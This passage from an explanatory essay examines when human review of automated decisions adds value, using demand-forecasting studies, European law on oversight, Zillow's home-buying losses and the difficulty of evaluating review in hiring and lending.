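Some human review serves purposes other than accuracy. A person refused a loan may want an explanation and a reviewer who can reverse the decision. European law reflects this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Forecasting studies can't measure the value of this kind of review, because a demand forecast isn't a decision about a particular person who might want to appeal.

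If the law or a firm's own principles require a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. Both meta-analyses found that people do better with AI on average, but the gain isn't guaranteed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which showing people a model's score didn't make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities.

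A reviewer who approves everything provides little accountability. For review to work as a safeguard, according to the same work, reviewers must know they may override the system, have the training and information to do so, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. Forecast value added does not measure any of this, but a firm can check some of it by counting how many appeals reach a reviewer, how much time each one gets and how many succeed.

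### Why demand forecasting is an unusual case

Demand forecasting is one of the easiest places to test whether human review works. The outcome is known within weeks, it is a number that most people accept, and a firm gets thousands of them. If planners' changes improve forecasts 57% of the time, as they did in the data from the household and personal care manufacturer, about 200 independent changes are enough to distinguish that rate from chance. A planning team can make that many changes in a month, while a company that overrules its hiring software 20 times a year would need a decade.

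The forecasting studies are also unusually realistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The planners in the forecasting studies were doing their actual jobs, using real information and under pressure from the sales department.

House buying is an intermediate case because a sale price is as clear as a sales figure but takes longer to arrive. Zillow had owned the median house it sold in October 2021 for 84 days. At the third quarter's rate of buying, the company would have bought about 9,000 more homes in that time. Listing prices gave an earlier warning, but sale prices came too late to correct the offers they were used to evaluate.

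Human review is even harder to evaluate in hiring and lending. A lender may wait years to see whether the applicants it accepted repay, and it never learns whether those it rejected would have. Managers may also disagree about whether someone is a good employee. Dell'Acqua could score the recruiters in his study only because the applicants had already taken a mathematics test. Firms can still use the forecasting studies' method of recording what the system proposed and what the reviewer changed, but they shouldn't assume the same results. Large cuts to a forecast usually help, but that gives no reason to expect that reviewers help when they reject applicants the software would have accepted.
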